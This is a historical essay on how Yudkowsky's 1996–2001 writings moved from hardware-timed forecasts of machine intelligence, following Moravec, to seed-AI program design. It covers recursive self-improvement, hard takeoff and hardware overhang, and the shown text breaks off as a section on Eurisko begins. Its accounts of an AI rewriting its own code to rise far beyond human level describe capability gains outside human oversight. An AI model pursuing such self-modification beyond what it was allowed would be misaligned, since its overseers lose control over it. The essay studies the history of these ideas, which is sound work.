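# From hardware timing to program design in Yudkowsky's early accounts of AI takeoff, 1996 to 2001

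## The author, the documents and the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI). Between 1996 and 2001 he published several long web documents about how machines might exceed human intelligence, and his account of the main obstacle changed. He began with the growth of computing power, much as the roboticist Hans Moravec had in estimating when computers would match the brain. He later put more weight on the design of a program that could improve itself.

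The change concerns whether smarter-than-human AI depends mainly on faster computers or on a better program, which is still an open question. On a hardware-timed account, machine intelligence arrives roughly when computers match the processing power of the brain. Anyone who accepts this can estimate how many operations per second a machine needs to do what a brain does (its human-equivalent computing power), then extend the trend in computer speed to predict when machines will reach that level. On a design-limited account, AI still lacks a good enough program. Faster machines may help people find that program, but the hardware trend alone does not determine when they will find it.

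The answer also affects how fast events move afterwards. If AI appears as soon as computers reach human-equivalent power, the program occupies the whole machine, and running it twice as fast requires a machine twice as powerful. If nobody finds the program until ten years later, and computing speed doubles every two years, the machines are by then 32 times as powerful as they need to be. The program could then run 32 times as fast, or in 32 copies, almost as soon as it works. This calculation assumes that the program needs no more computing power than a brain does and that it can be sped up or copied without losing efficiency. A clumsy first program might not meet either assumption.

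### Terms

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky generally used the name for a doubling of computing speed, a related but different quantity, and the interval he gave varied. He took it to be about 18 months in a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, and two years elsewhere. Over twenty years, doubling every two years multiplies speed by about 1,000, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 10,000.

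"Singularity" has several meanings in writing about the future. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, which he expected once technology created entities with greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) used it for the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, rather than the change that would follow. His definition doesn't specify how soon this would happen or how quickly it would unfold.

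Takeoff is AI's rise from below or near human level to far above it. A "hard" takeoff lasts hours to weeks and a "soft" one lasts years. Hardware overhang is existing computing power beyond what a new AI program needs. The program or its owners can use this surplus at once to speed the program up, copy it or enlarge it. The 32-fold surplus in the example above is a hardware overhang. The phrase came into common use only after these documents were written, but the idea is directly relevant to them.

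In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture, meaning the way its parts are organised and work together. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. Yudkowsky wrote that the cycle would end when the AI either reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials with molecular precision. In this definition, hardware limits how far an AI can improve on a given machine, but it does not determine when takeoff happens.

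Yudkowsky's short notice for the Foresight Institute, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, defines seed AI only by the ability to understand and rewrite source code. The LessWrong entry *Seed AI* adds that the rewriting happens without human intervention, a condition absent from both of Yudkowsky's definitions.

The idea of machines that design better machines is much older than the term, and the British mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Yudkowsky credits Good with the thesis in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks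 from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human being, whereas the seed AI in Yudkowsky's *Plan* is "initially dumber than human" and has to reach the human level by changing itself. Good's premise does not cover that earlier stage, because a machine below the human level may be a worse designer than the people who built it.

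In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky told another member of the list that he had invented the term "seed AI". He had used it in public more than a year earlier, in the announcement of his first design document, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), which lists "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of several alternative titles. LessWrong also credits him with the term, but he founded that site, so its entry adds little independent support.

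### From a mailing list to an institute

In November 1996 Yudkowsky was 17 and had no affiliation with a university, company or laboratory. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He published his work on personal web pages and defended it on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in life extension, nanotechnology and human enhancement. Yudkowsky (1996) announced two pages to the list on 18 November, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. "Staring into the Singularity" was about the incomprehensibility of beings smarter than humans, and it advised readers to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The companion page, "Algernon's Law", covered ways to raise human intelligence with the technology of the time.

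In September 1998 the list's members debated Vinge's idea of the Singularity. A selection of fifteen posts from the debate, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), includes contributions from Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, doubted that human-level AI would lead at once to AI far beyond it. Yudkowsky set out to answer him by listing the properties of a self-improving program that would affect the outcome. He recalled in his announcement that at about three in the morning he realised these properties should probably have a separate page, which became "Coding a Transhuman AI". His reply to the debate became "Singularity Analysis", and he announced the two about an hour apart on the evening of 7 September.

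Yudkowsky had no institute at this stage, but he soon proposed one. On 1 January 2000 he made public *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, a 403-kilobyte document that set out a sequence of technologies, a strategy for developing them and estimates of the cost. A section headed "Starting a Singularity Institute" proposed a nonprofit that could take tax-deductible donations and apply for foundation grants. It would pay for a first prototype and later for the project to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers. His best guess was that the work needed about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that it could survive for at least three years. He thought at least three part-time volunteers could make a slow start with no money.

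Yudkowsky wrote that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder and appealed for somebody with the energy and charisma to do so, since he regarded work on the AI as his main task. He also warned that he would soon have to help only part-time unless he found funding. In May 2000 he still signed *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* only as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology.

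The Singularity Institute came into existence in July 2000, according to a note that Yudkowsky added to the *Plan*. Under the heading on how to start the institute, he added a shorter note: "It's been initiated." The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) also dates its work from 2000. The organisation later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and reissues of its early publications carry that name.

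### The documents and their dates

Seven documents carry most of the evidence for Yudkowsky's views in these years. He wrote five of them before the Institute existed.

| Document | First public date | Evidence for the text |
|---|---|---|
| "Staring into the Singularity" | 18 November 1996 | Passages quoted in December 1996; revision 1.2.5, apparently of May 2001 |
| "Coding a Transhuman AI" | 7 September 1998 | Contents list of a half-finished version; later quotations |
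| "Singularity Analysis" | 7 September 1998 | Complete copy with a 1998 copyright notice |
| "The Plan to Singularity" | 1 January 2000 (copyright 1999 and 2000) | Original contents list; copy of revision 1.0.10, April 2001 |
| "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a" | 18 May 2000 | Announcement and publication notice |
| "General Intelligence and Seed AI" | 18 May 2001 | Institute web publication; list message of August 2001 |
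| "Creating Friendly AI" 1.0 | 15 June 2001 | Later reissue under the Institute's new name |

Yudkowsky revised his pages in place, often without marking the changes, so some of the text may be later than the year attached to the title. The mailing-list messages are more reliable evidence of what he was prepared to say on a given day, because they carry the date and time of sending. None of this material represents his present opinion. On his personal website, he calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

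"Staring into the Singularity" is the most difficult of the documents. The best-known version opens with computing speeds that double every two years. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted this opening on her blog, together with a date of 2021 worked out from the trend, but it may not have been the starting point in 1996. Yudkowsky (1996) quoted passages from the essay in *Re: Singularity-worship* on 3 December, two weeks after the essay was published. Those passages concern the nature of smartness and do not mention a hardware trend. He introduced his definition of smartness as "the first paragraph". If he meant the first paragraph of the whole essay, the opening on computing speeds is a later addition, but he may have meant only the first paragraph of the definition.

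The question about doubling speeds appears in a web directory's summary of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001). The directory gives the date 27 May 2001, which may be when an archive copied the page rather than when Yudkowsky revised it. On this evidence, he could have written the opening at any time from November 1996 to May 2001, so the opening alone cannot establish what he believed in 1996.

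Yudkowsky called the September 1998 version of the first "Coding a Transhuman AI" temporary and about half complete, at 210 kilobytes. He listed only the sections he had finished, including those on seed AIs, self-enhancement, goals and "The AI Advantage". Some of its wording survives in quotation, such as a passage on computer models of human vision to which he replied in June 1999, in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*. The second version, 2.0a, was a new publication of about 180 kilobytes, so a statement in it is not evidence for the 1998 text. Yudkowsky described its finished sections as complete in themselves and the whole as "only the beginning".

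Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) survives in much better condition. Another website has a complete copy, with a copyright notice for 1998 alone. Its terms allowed anyone to reproduce the page as long as they left nothing out and marked any changes. The copy's length can be compared with the 65 kilobytes that Yudkowsky announced in *SITE: Singularity Analysis* (1998). A list message from the same month, *Human AI to superhuman*, is a better check on the wording, because it contains a passage on computing power that matches the copy. That makes *Singularity Analysis* the safest source for Yudkowsky's views on hardware in 1998. It also preserves a few lines from the first "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he quoted to summarise his answer to More.

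The surviving copy of the *Plan* contains text from different dates. Yudkowsky last modified it on 25 April 2001, nearly sixteen months after he made it public, and he warns in his notes that the founding of the Institute had made much of it obsolete. The main headings still match the contents list of January 2000, and he seems to have added warnings to old sections rather than rewritten them. His remark that he has been putting up websites in the service of the Singularity for three years supports this, because three years counted from the announcement of "Staring" fits the end of 1999, not 2001. He also says that he has abandoned a former part of the plan, using computers across the Internet to run the final AI program, but that sentence doesn't show whether he dropped it before or after January 2000.

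The two documents from 2001 belong to the Institute. "General Intelligence and Seed AI" is the length of a short book. Yudkowsky (2001) referred readers to it in a message titled *Milestones for GISAI* on 5 August 2001. The archived message links to a web address that the Institute adopted much later, so someone has since changed at least the links. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* is available as a reissue of about 280 pages, with a glossary and a version history. The reissue keeps the date of June 2001, but its typesetting and publisher's name are later.

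## Dating machine intelligence by computing power, 1988 to 1996

When Yudkowsky published "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, Hans Moravec had been arguing for twenty years that AI lacked enough computing power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) considered how to measure the processing power of nervous systems and computers, and discussed its growth. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared the two to make a forecast with dates.

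Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gave a full account of the method with revised figures. He submitted the article in December 1997, a year after Yudkowsky's essay, so the essay could have drawn on *Mind Children* but not on this article.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose work programmers had already reproduced, so that he could count the instructions a computer needed to do it. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job when they picked out edges and movement in video.

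About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each one signals differences in light intensity, over space or time, in its own small patch of the image. Moravec counted this as a million detections per image and took the retina to process about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's work therefore came to

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second.

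Moravec estimated that matching the human retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the whole brain, with a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's multiplication by 100,000 is open to challenge because he scaled by size when he could have scaled by the number of neurons. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given one million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. By using size, he in effect assumed that an average neuron in the brain does 100 times as much computing as one in the retina.

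The estimate also depends on how efficient the program is. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. He meant his figure for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so a less efficient program would need more computing power.

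Moravec supported the figure with a comparison from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would give man and machine about equal power for the game. But he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If it were one three-hundredth, the same match would imply a brain of about a billion MIPS.

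Moravec also compared memory, allowing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. This gives 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, roughly the ratio that computers had kept throughout their history. He attributed the match to people configuring computers to work at a human pace. If he was right, the match adds little support to the estimate.

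The date Moravec predicted depended on the price of the computer. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of 100 of his target. He expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. Scientists needed such machines for physical simulations that nothing else could do, and he argued that it made no sense to use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for much less. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000, and he expected computers at that price to be fast enough in the 2020s.

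*Mind Children* contains the same pair of dates. Moravec's estimate for the brain was then 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of the later figure. He calculated that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have this power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. The dates are twenty years apart because of the difference in price. If computing power rises in proportion to price, $10 million buys 10,000 times as much as $1,000, and a 10,000-fold improvement takes 13.3 doublings, or 20 years at 18 months per doubling.

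Quoting only Moravec's supercomputer date makes it sound as though he expected human-level AI by 2010. His forecast was still in dispute in 2021, when Yudkowsky attacked Moravec's method and readers of *Mind Children* objected that Yudkowsky had misread the book's prediction.

Between the book and the article, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. He still moved his date for cheap machines slightly earlier, from 2030 to some time in the 2020s, because he now thought computing power was growing faster. He estimated that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

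Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a chapter from his next book, put the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. Personal computers would reach that speed in 2017 if each doubling took 12 months, in 2027 if it took 18 months, and in 2037 if it took two years. Personal computers cost a few thousand dollars in 1997, so a $1,000 machine would need another doubling or two.

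### What an error does to the date

If matching the brain takes R instructions a second, a present machine performs C, and speed doubles every T years, machines will reach the brain's level in T × log₂(R/C) years. Because of the logarithm, even a tenfold error in R moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, which is 5 years if each doubling takes 18 months and 6.6 years if each takes 24.

| If the brain needs | Extra doublings | Delay at 12 months each | Delay at 18 months each | Delay at 24 months each |
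|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times more | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times more | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times more | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |

Moravec's method looked robust because he could be very uncertain about the brain's computing power and still name a decade for machine intelligence. If a critic showed that his use of the retina, the 100 instructions per detection or the scaling by size had put the estimate off by a factor of ten, the forecast would shift by only a few years. With computing power doubling every 18 months, even the hundredfold difference between scaling by size and scaling by neurons shifts the forecast by only 10 years.

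The doubling time has a much larger effect, because any change to it applies to every doubling. An extra six months per doubling delays the result by ten years over 20 doublings. The trend also has to last for the whole forecast period, and many engineers doubted that it would. Moravec answered that experienced engineers had written that the end was near in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, and that progress had then sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996 as chip features approached 0.1 micrometres. He replied that laboratories already had possible successors to the conventional transistor, including devices that work better as they shrink, and that the industry had the money to develop them when needed.

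### Whether programs keep pace with computers

Moravec assumed that software would keep pace with hardware, which let him turn a date for hardware into a date for intelligent machines. The retina calculation does not support this assumption. He treated it as a pattern anyone could see in the history of the field, with AI programs improving at about the rate at which researchers got access to faster computers.

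AI had made disappointing progress by 1990 even though computers had become vastly cheaper and faster over thirty years, which seemed to count against Moravec's view. He answered that AI researchers had not benefited, because their budget for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. In the mid-1960s, with generous defence funding, they used supercomputers that cost $10 million. They used million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The typical AI program therefore ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which Moravec rated as barely the brainpower of an insect. He called this period the "long stall".

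After 1990 the machines in AI laboratories could not become much cheaper, and their power began to rise. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and more than 100 by 1997. Moravec pointed out that in those years programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

Moravec used chess as an example of a field where computing power had not stalled, because its prestige had led computer companies and designers of special machines to supply it with fast hardware all along. The rating of the best programs rose steadily from about 800 in 1956, the level of a small child, to more than 2,700 in 1997, that of a world champion. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions, but above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

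He also described how extra computing power could make programming easier by letting programs learn what people would otherwise have to write. At 1 MIPS the best vision programs were finely handcrafted, because they could not waste an instruction. At 100 MIPS a program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses, with so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure could choose them better than a programmer. Good programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s, at 10 MIPS, relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while those above 100 MIPS learned unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

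This is a serious defence, and its best part is the explanation of the stall, which accounts for thirty years that otherwise look like a refutation. It shows that too little computing power can hold AI back, but not that enough computing power leads to the right program. Researchers in the 1990s had faster machines, but they also had new learning methods, which somebody had to invent. The examples also come from vision, speech, reading and chess, where researchers already knew roughly what the program should compute. Moravec extrapolated from these to general intelligence, for which nobody had a working program, even a slow one.

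John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had rejected the premise from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. McCarthy thought the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. The view that program design was the limiting factor is therefore as old as Moravec's view, and McCarthy held it in a stronger form than most later writers.

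Moravec returned to this disagreement in *Ripples and Puddles* (April 2000), where he attributed to some AI practitioners the view that hardware was already sufficient and only difficult conceptual problems remained. He allowed that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it preposterous for sensing, because ears and eyes deliver megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer yet built. His concession about reasoning matters for a program that mainly reasons about and rewrites its own code. Such a program might not need human sight and hearing, so the argument from the retina has much less force in its case.

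### Vinge and Bostrom on the missing program

Vinge (1993), in an essay that also appears under the title *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, relied on the same hardware trend and cited Moravec for it. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to human minds. Three of the four depended largely on better hardware. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the range because the writer Charles Platt had observed that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years.

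Vinge thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-level AI before computers were as powerful as a brain. In a parenthesis, he allowed that someone might create the equivalent of a human mind on weaker hardware if they accepted that it would run slowly. He called this far-fetched, but Moravec's robots are a modest example of the same tradeoff. Moravec rated the task of finding three-dimensional objects in clutter at 10,000 MIPS, based on programs that succeeded on 10 MIPS machines but took about an hour.

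In the same parenthesis, Vinge said he thought it more likely that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because writing the software would be a tricky process with many false starts and experiments. Machine intelligence would then arrive later than brain-equivalent hardware, and the first such machine would have computing power to spare. Vinge did not pursue that consequence. He expected events to move quickly afterwards because smarter minds would speed up progress and create still smarter ones.

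He also reported how widely experts disagreed about the brain's computing power. In August 1992 the supercomputer manufacturer Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

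A shortfall of ten billion is 33 doublings, or 50 to 66 years at the usual rates. Vinge thought an error that large could prevent the Singularity, not just delay it. If the brain were that powerful, he argued, engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, and progress in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. On this view, the hardware trend needs some help from machine intelligence to continue, so it would end if the forecast had underestimated the brain by enough.

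In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom kept the hardware calculation and gave software its own section. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as his lower figure for the brain. For the upper figure, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate of the brain's computing power in 2004 if their speed doubled every 12 months, or in 2008 if it doubled every 18 months. They would reach the upper estimate in 2015 or 2024. The thousandfold difference between the estimates therefore moved his dates by only 11 to 16 years. He allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had machines of this capacity. He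 also doubted that Moore's Law had much predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, and both of his dates for the upper estimate fall after that period.

Bostrom's two figures differ partly in how much they assume programmers know. The upper one is enough to simulate every neuron individually. The lower one requires programmers to replace groups of a thousand neurons with something that does the same job using much less computing power. Bostrom thought they might learn to do this only after they had built a human-equivalent AI. In that case, the first human-level program would use as much as a thousand times more computing power than a refined version, and refining it would free most of the machine's capacity.

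Bostrom thought the software could come from imitating the brain, which would require suitable learning rules, an adequate initial structure and plenty of sensory input. He considered the initial structure a serious problem and accepted that the work could be unexpectedly hard if evolution had wired each mental ability separately. He still expected sufficient hardware before the end of the first quarter of the twenty-first century and superhuman AI within the century's first third. He argued that the software would be ready at about the same time as the hardware, whereas Moravec had relied mainly on the past record.

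### The dates in "Staring into the Singularity"

Messages from November 1996 show that Yudkowsky was already arguing from computing speed when the essay appeared, even if its well-known opening was added later. On 16 November, two days before he announced the essay, he debated Robin Hanson on the Extropians list. Hanson had suggested that the difficulty of becoming smarter might increase so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each further improvement. Yudkowsky replied that no improvement in smartness was necessary, only "recursive Moore's Law".

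Yudkowsky argued that computers would eventually do the research that makes computers faster. Suppose doubling computing speed takes two years of work. Researchers who are themselves computers finish the first doubling in two years. On the new hardware they think twice as fast, with no change to their program, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point the calculated speed becomes infinite.

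Yudkowsky supplied numbers twelve days later, in a letter to someone who had spoken about nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and computers of the time at 10¹². He assumed that computing speed doubled every 18 months and concluded that the Singularity would occur in about 2025. On these figures, computers had to become 100,000 times faster to match the brain, which takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, and gives a date of late 2021. The runaway, starting from an 18-month doubling time, would then take another three years.

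Yudkowsky told his correspondent that the essay expanded these arguments and answered the question "When?". So within ten days of its announcement, the essay contained a hardware argument and some kind of date, although the announcement mentioned neither. He called the arguments "totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not keep doubling until it outweighs the world, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. He was already using the extrapolation as a simple introduction to the subject and did not believe it literally.

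In *Singularity*, a message of 18 September 1998, Hanson (1998) quoted an early version of the essay's dating passage from the web address that Yudkowsky had given for the essay in December 1996. In this version, computer performance doubles "every couple of years" and computers reach human equivalence in about 2035. The year 2021 appears in the text that Papworth quoted in 2005.

| Text | Doubling time | Event | Date |
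|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's letter, November 1996 | 18 months | The Singularity | About 2025 |
| Essay as Hanson quoted it, September 1998 | About two years | Computers reach human equivalence | About 2035 |
| Essay as Papworth quoted it, October 2005 | "Current doubling time", unspecified | Computing speed and brain estimate "match" | 2021 |

The evidence from 1996 gives 2025 for the Singularity, and the earlier of the two quoted versions of the essay gives 2035 for the hardware, so it is wrong to cite 2021 as the forecast Yudkowsky published that year. He may have taken 2021 from his old figures, which put computers level with the brain in that year, but he could have reached it by another calculation. The 2035 date must rest on different assumptions, because the figures in the letter give 2030 with a doubling time of two years, and Hanson's quotation omits the essay's estimate of the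 brain's computing power.

Yudkowsky's debt to Moravec is also less direct than the similarity of their arguments suggests. Yudkowsky does not name Moravec in the letter or in the passages that Hanson and Papworth quoted. The figure of 10¹⁷ is 10,000 times larger than the one in *Mind Children*. It matches Bostrom's upper figure, which suggests that it came from a count of neurons and synapses, not from the retina. Yudkowsky shared Moravec's general procedure, but he could have learned it from *Mind Children*, Vinge's essay, or other members of the list, who were familiar with such calculations.

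Moravec's and Yudkowsky's dates are similar partly by accident. Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s, and Yudkowsky's letter implies that machines would match it in 2021. But Yudkowsky's estimate of the brain's computing power was 1,000 times higher than the one in Moravec's article, which adds ten doublings. Yudkowsky also started from the speed of the largest supercomputers, 10¹² operations a second, while Moravec was forecasting when a $1,000 machine would match the brain. The higher estimate and the more expensive computer roughly cancel out, so neither forecast confirms the other.

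Other members of the list disputed the trend at once. Eugene Leitl replied on 18 November, denying that computer power doubled every two years. He thought development was discontinuous and already near saturation, with memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, hardly rising. He expected a jump when machines with many processors became common, then a halt at the physical limits of chip manufacture until nanotechnology arrived. If Leitl was right, nobody could date machine intelligence by extending a smooth curve.

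In 1998, Hanson objected to the essay's assumption that twice as much thinking produces improvements twice as fast. He could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant the thinking of everyone on Earth or only of those who design computers, and he found problems with both. The human population had grown greatly over long periods in which computer hardware did not improve at all, and he did not expect that doubling the number of designers next year would double the pace of improvement. The four-year runaway depends on the pace rising in exact proportion to the amount of thinking. If each doubling of thinking speed shortens the time to the next doubling by less than half, the runaway takes longer, and if that time does not shrink at all, Moore's Law continues.

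Yudkowsky could have replied by citing the essay itself, where he called the projection "fairly pessimistic" because it assumed that only speed would improve, and asked what would happen if the quality of thought improved too. He used hardware to set the date and gave better minds as a reason to expect something faster or stranger. He gave no rule for how improvements in quality would build on one another, and Hanson remarked that this left little to discuss. Yudkowsky himself qualified the essay's argument that same year.

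## 1998: computing power and program design in one model

Hanson sent his objection to the Moore's Law argument on 18 September 1998. Yudkowsky replied less than three hours later and declined to defend most of what Hanson had attacked. He said the passage in "Staring" was an introduction to explosive growth and positive feedback, not a technical argument. He wrote that recursive Moore's Law, as a scenario, "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for extending the 18-month doubling time forever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He added that the scenario left out nanotechnology and quantum computing.

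Yudkowsky kept a weaker claim, which he called a "least-case argument": once AIs can affect how fast technology improves, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already occurred, and the past pace of human progress is no longer a guide. Hanson could accept this and still disagree about the result. He had asked how much extra thinking speeds up improvement, and Yudkowsky answered only that positive feedback speeds things up vastly and tends to push them to extremes.

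Yudkowsky then thought that, given a machine as powerful as the brain and the assistance of a "Manhattan Project", he could have an AI with superhuman scientific and technological abilities within five years. The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With substantially less computing power than a brain, the work would probably take ten years, and a large fraction of the Internet of 1998 would be enough to run the result. The date now depended more on the programmers and on when a large project began than on computing power, whereas in his 1996 letter it had depended on the speed of computers.

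Yudkowsky based his five-year forecast on confidence in his own design. He wrote that he believed the Singularity would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He never had a project on that scale, so the forecast was never tested.

Max More's objection was about program design. He raised it in a discussion of Vinge's essay, and *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Good, Moravec, More and Yudkowsky among the people Hanson invited to take part. More doubted a quick jump to superhuman AI because people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. Without better ideas about intelligence, he did not expect faster thinking to make a major difference.

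Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it concerned human-level AI and cognitive science and so had an answer. He answered it in "Singularity Analysis", relying on the design he had described in "Coding a Transhuman AI". Both appeared eleven days before his exchange with Hanson about Moore's Law, so he already had another argument for a rapid takeoff when he gave up the old one.

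### Modules and a sense for code

The AI in "Coding" consisted of domain modules, which Yudkowsky shortened to "domdules". Each module dealt with one kind of subject matter, much as the brain's visual cortex deals with sight. He took the idea partly from the vision scientist David Marr, who had described how a visual system turns a flat image into a model of solid objects. The system first extracts simple features from the image, then builds more complex features from those, in a fixed order. Yudkowsky later credited Marr with inventing the domain module first, but added that a seed AI needed the same treatment for code rather than vision.

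Yudkowsky called the module for code a "codic cortex". Human programmers read code as text and work out its behaviour by conscious reasoning, which he compared in "Singularity Analysis" to learning geometry without a visual cortex. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive a program's structure directly, both when writing the program and when running it. It would no more need a programming language than people need conscious geometry when they look at a chair. He expected debugging to become very easy.

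In a May 2000 message, *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that the codic cortex does not turn goals into designs. It detects low-level features of code, then larger ones, and it can picture a high-level feature in terms of its low-level parts. If the 1998 version had the same limit, it would help an AI see what its program does, but other parts of the AI would have to decide what the program should do instead.

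Yudkowsky also expected an AI to gain from combining human-style thought with fast, simple computation, which he called "the AI Advantage". His example was a merger of Kasparov and Deep Blue. Such a player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while the machine examined a million moves, then carry on thinking. With closer integration, the player might consider only a dozen positions, each five moves ahead and among the most plausible out of a million. Yudkowsky thought an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level because it would also have this advantage.

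Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked how the AI would know that a new version of itself was better. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time instead of designing a whole new AI, and that a module is much easier to test than a mind. The AI could measure a module's speed, how deeply it searched, or its results on small practice problems. A new chess module would have to do better against Deep Blue than the old one had. The AI as a whole would be better if it had become better at redesigning modules.

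An AI can make an existing routine run faster without knowing why the program contains it, but to add a new ability, it has to know what the parts are for and how a new part would fit among them. Yudkowsky therefore expected that an AI without this understanding of architecture could only "optimize optimizers". He predicted that the AI would stall at this stage and that "once the AI breaks through it will go all the way". He also allowed for another stall below the human level, if the AI finished optimising itself but still lacked the computing power for human intelligence.

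### Eurisko as a precedent

Yudkowsky had one historical example of a program that improved itself and then stopped. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s as the successor to his Automated Mathematician (AM). The journalist Johnson (1984) described both programs in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, largely from Lenat's own account.

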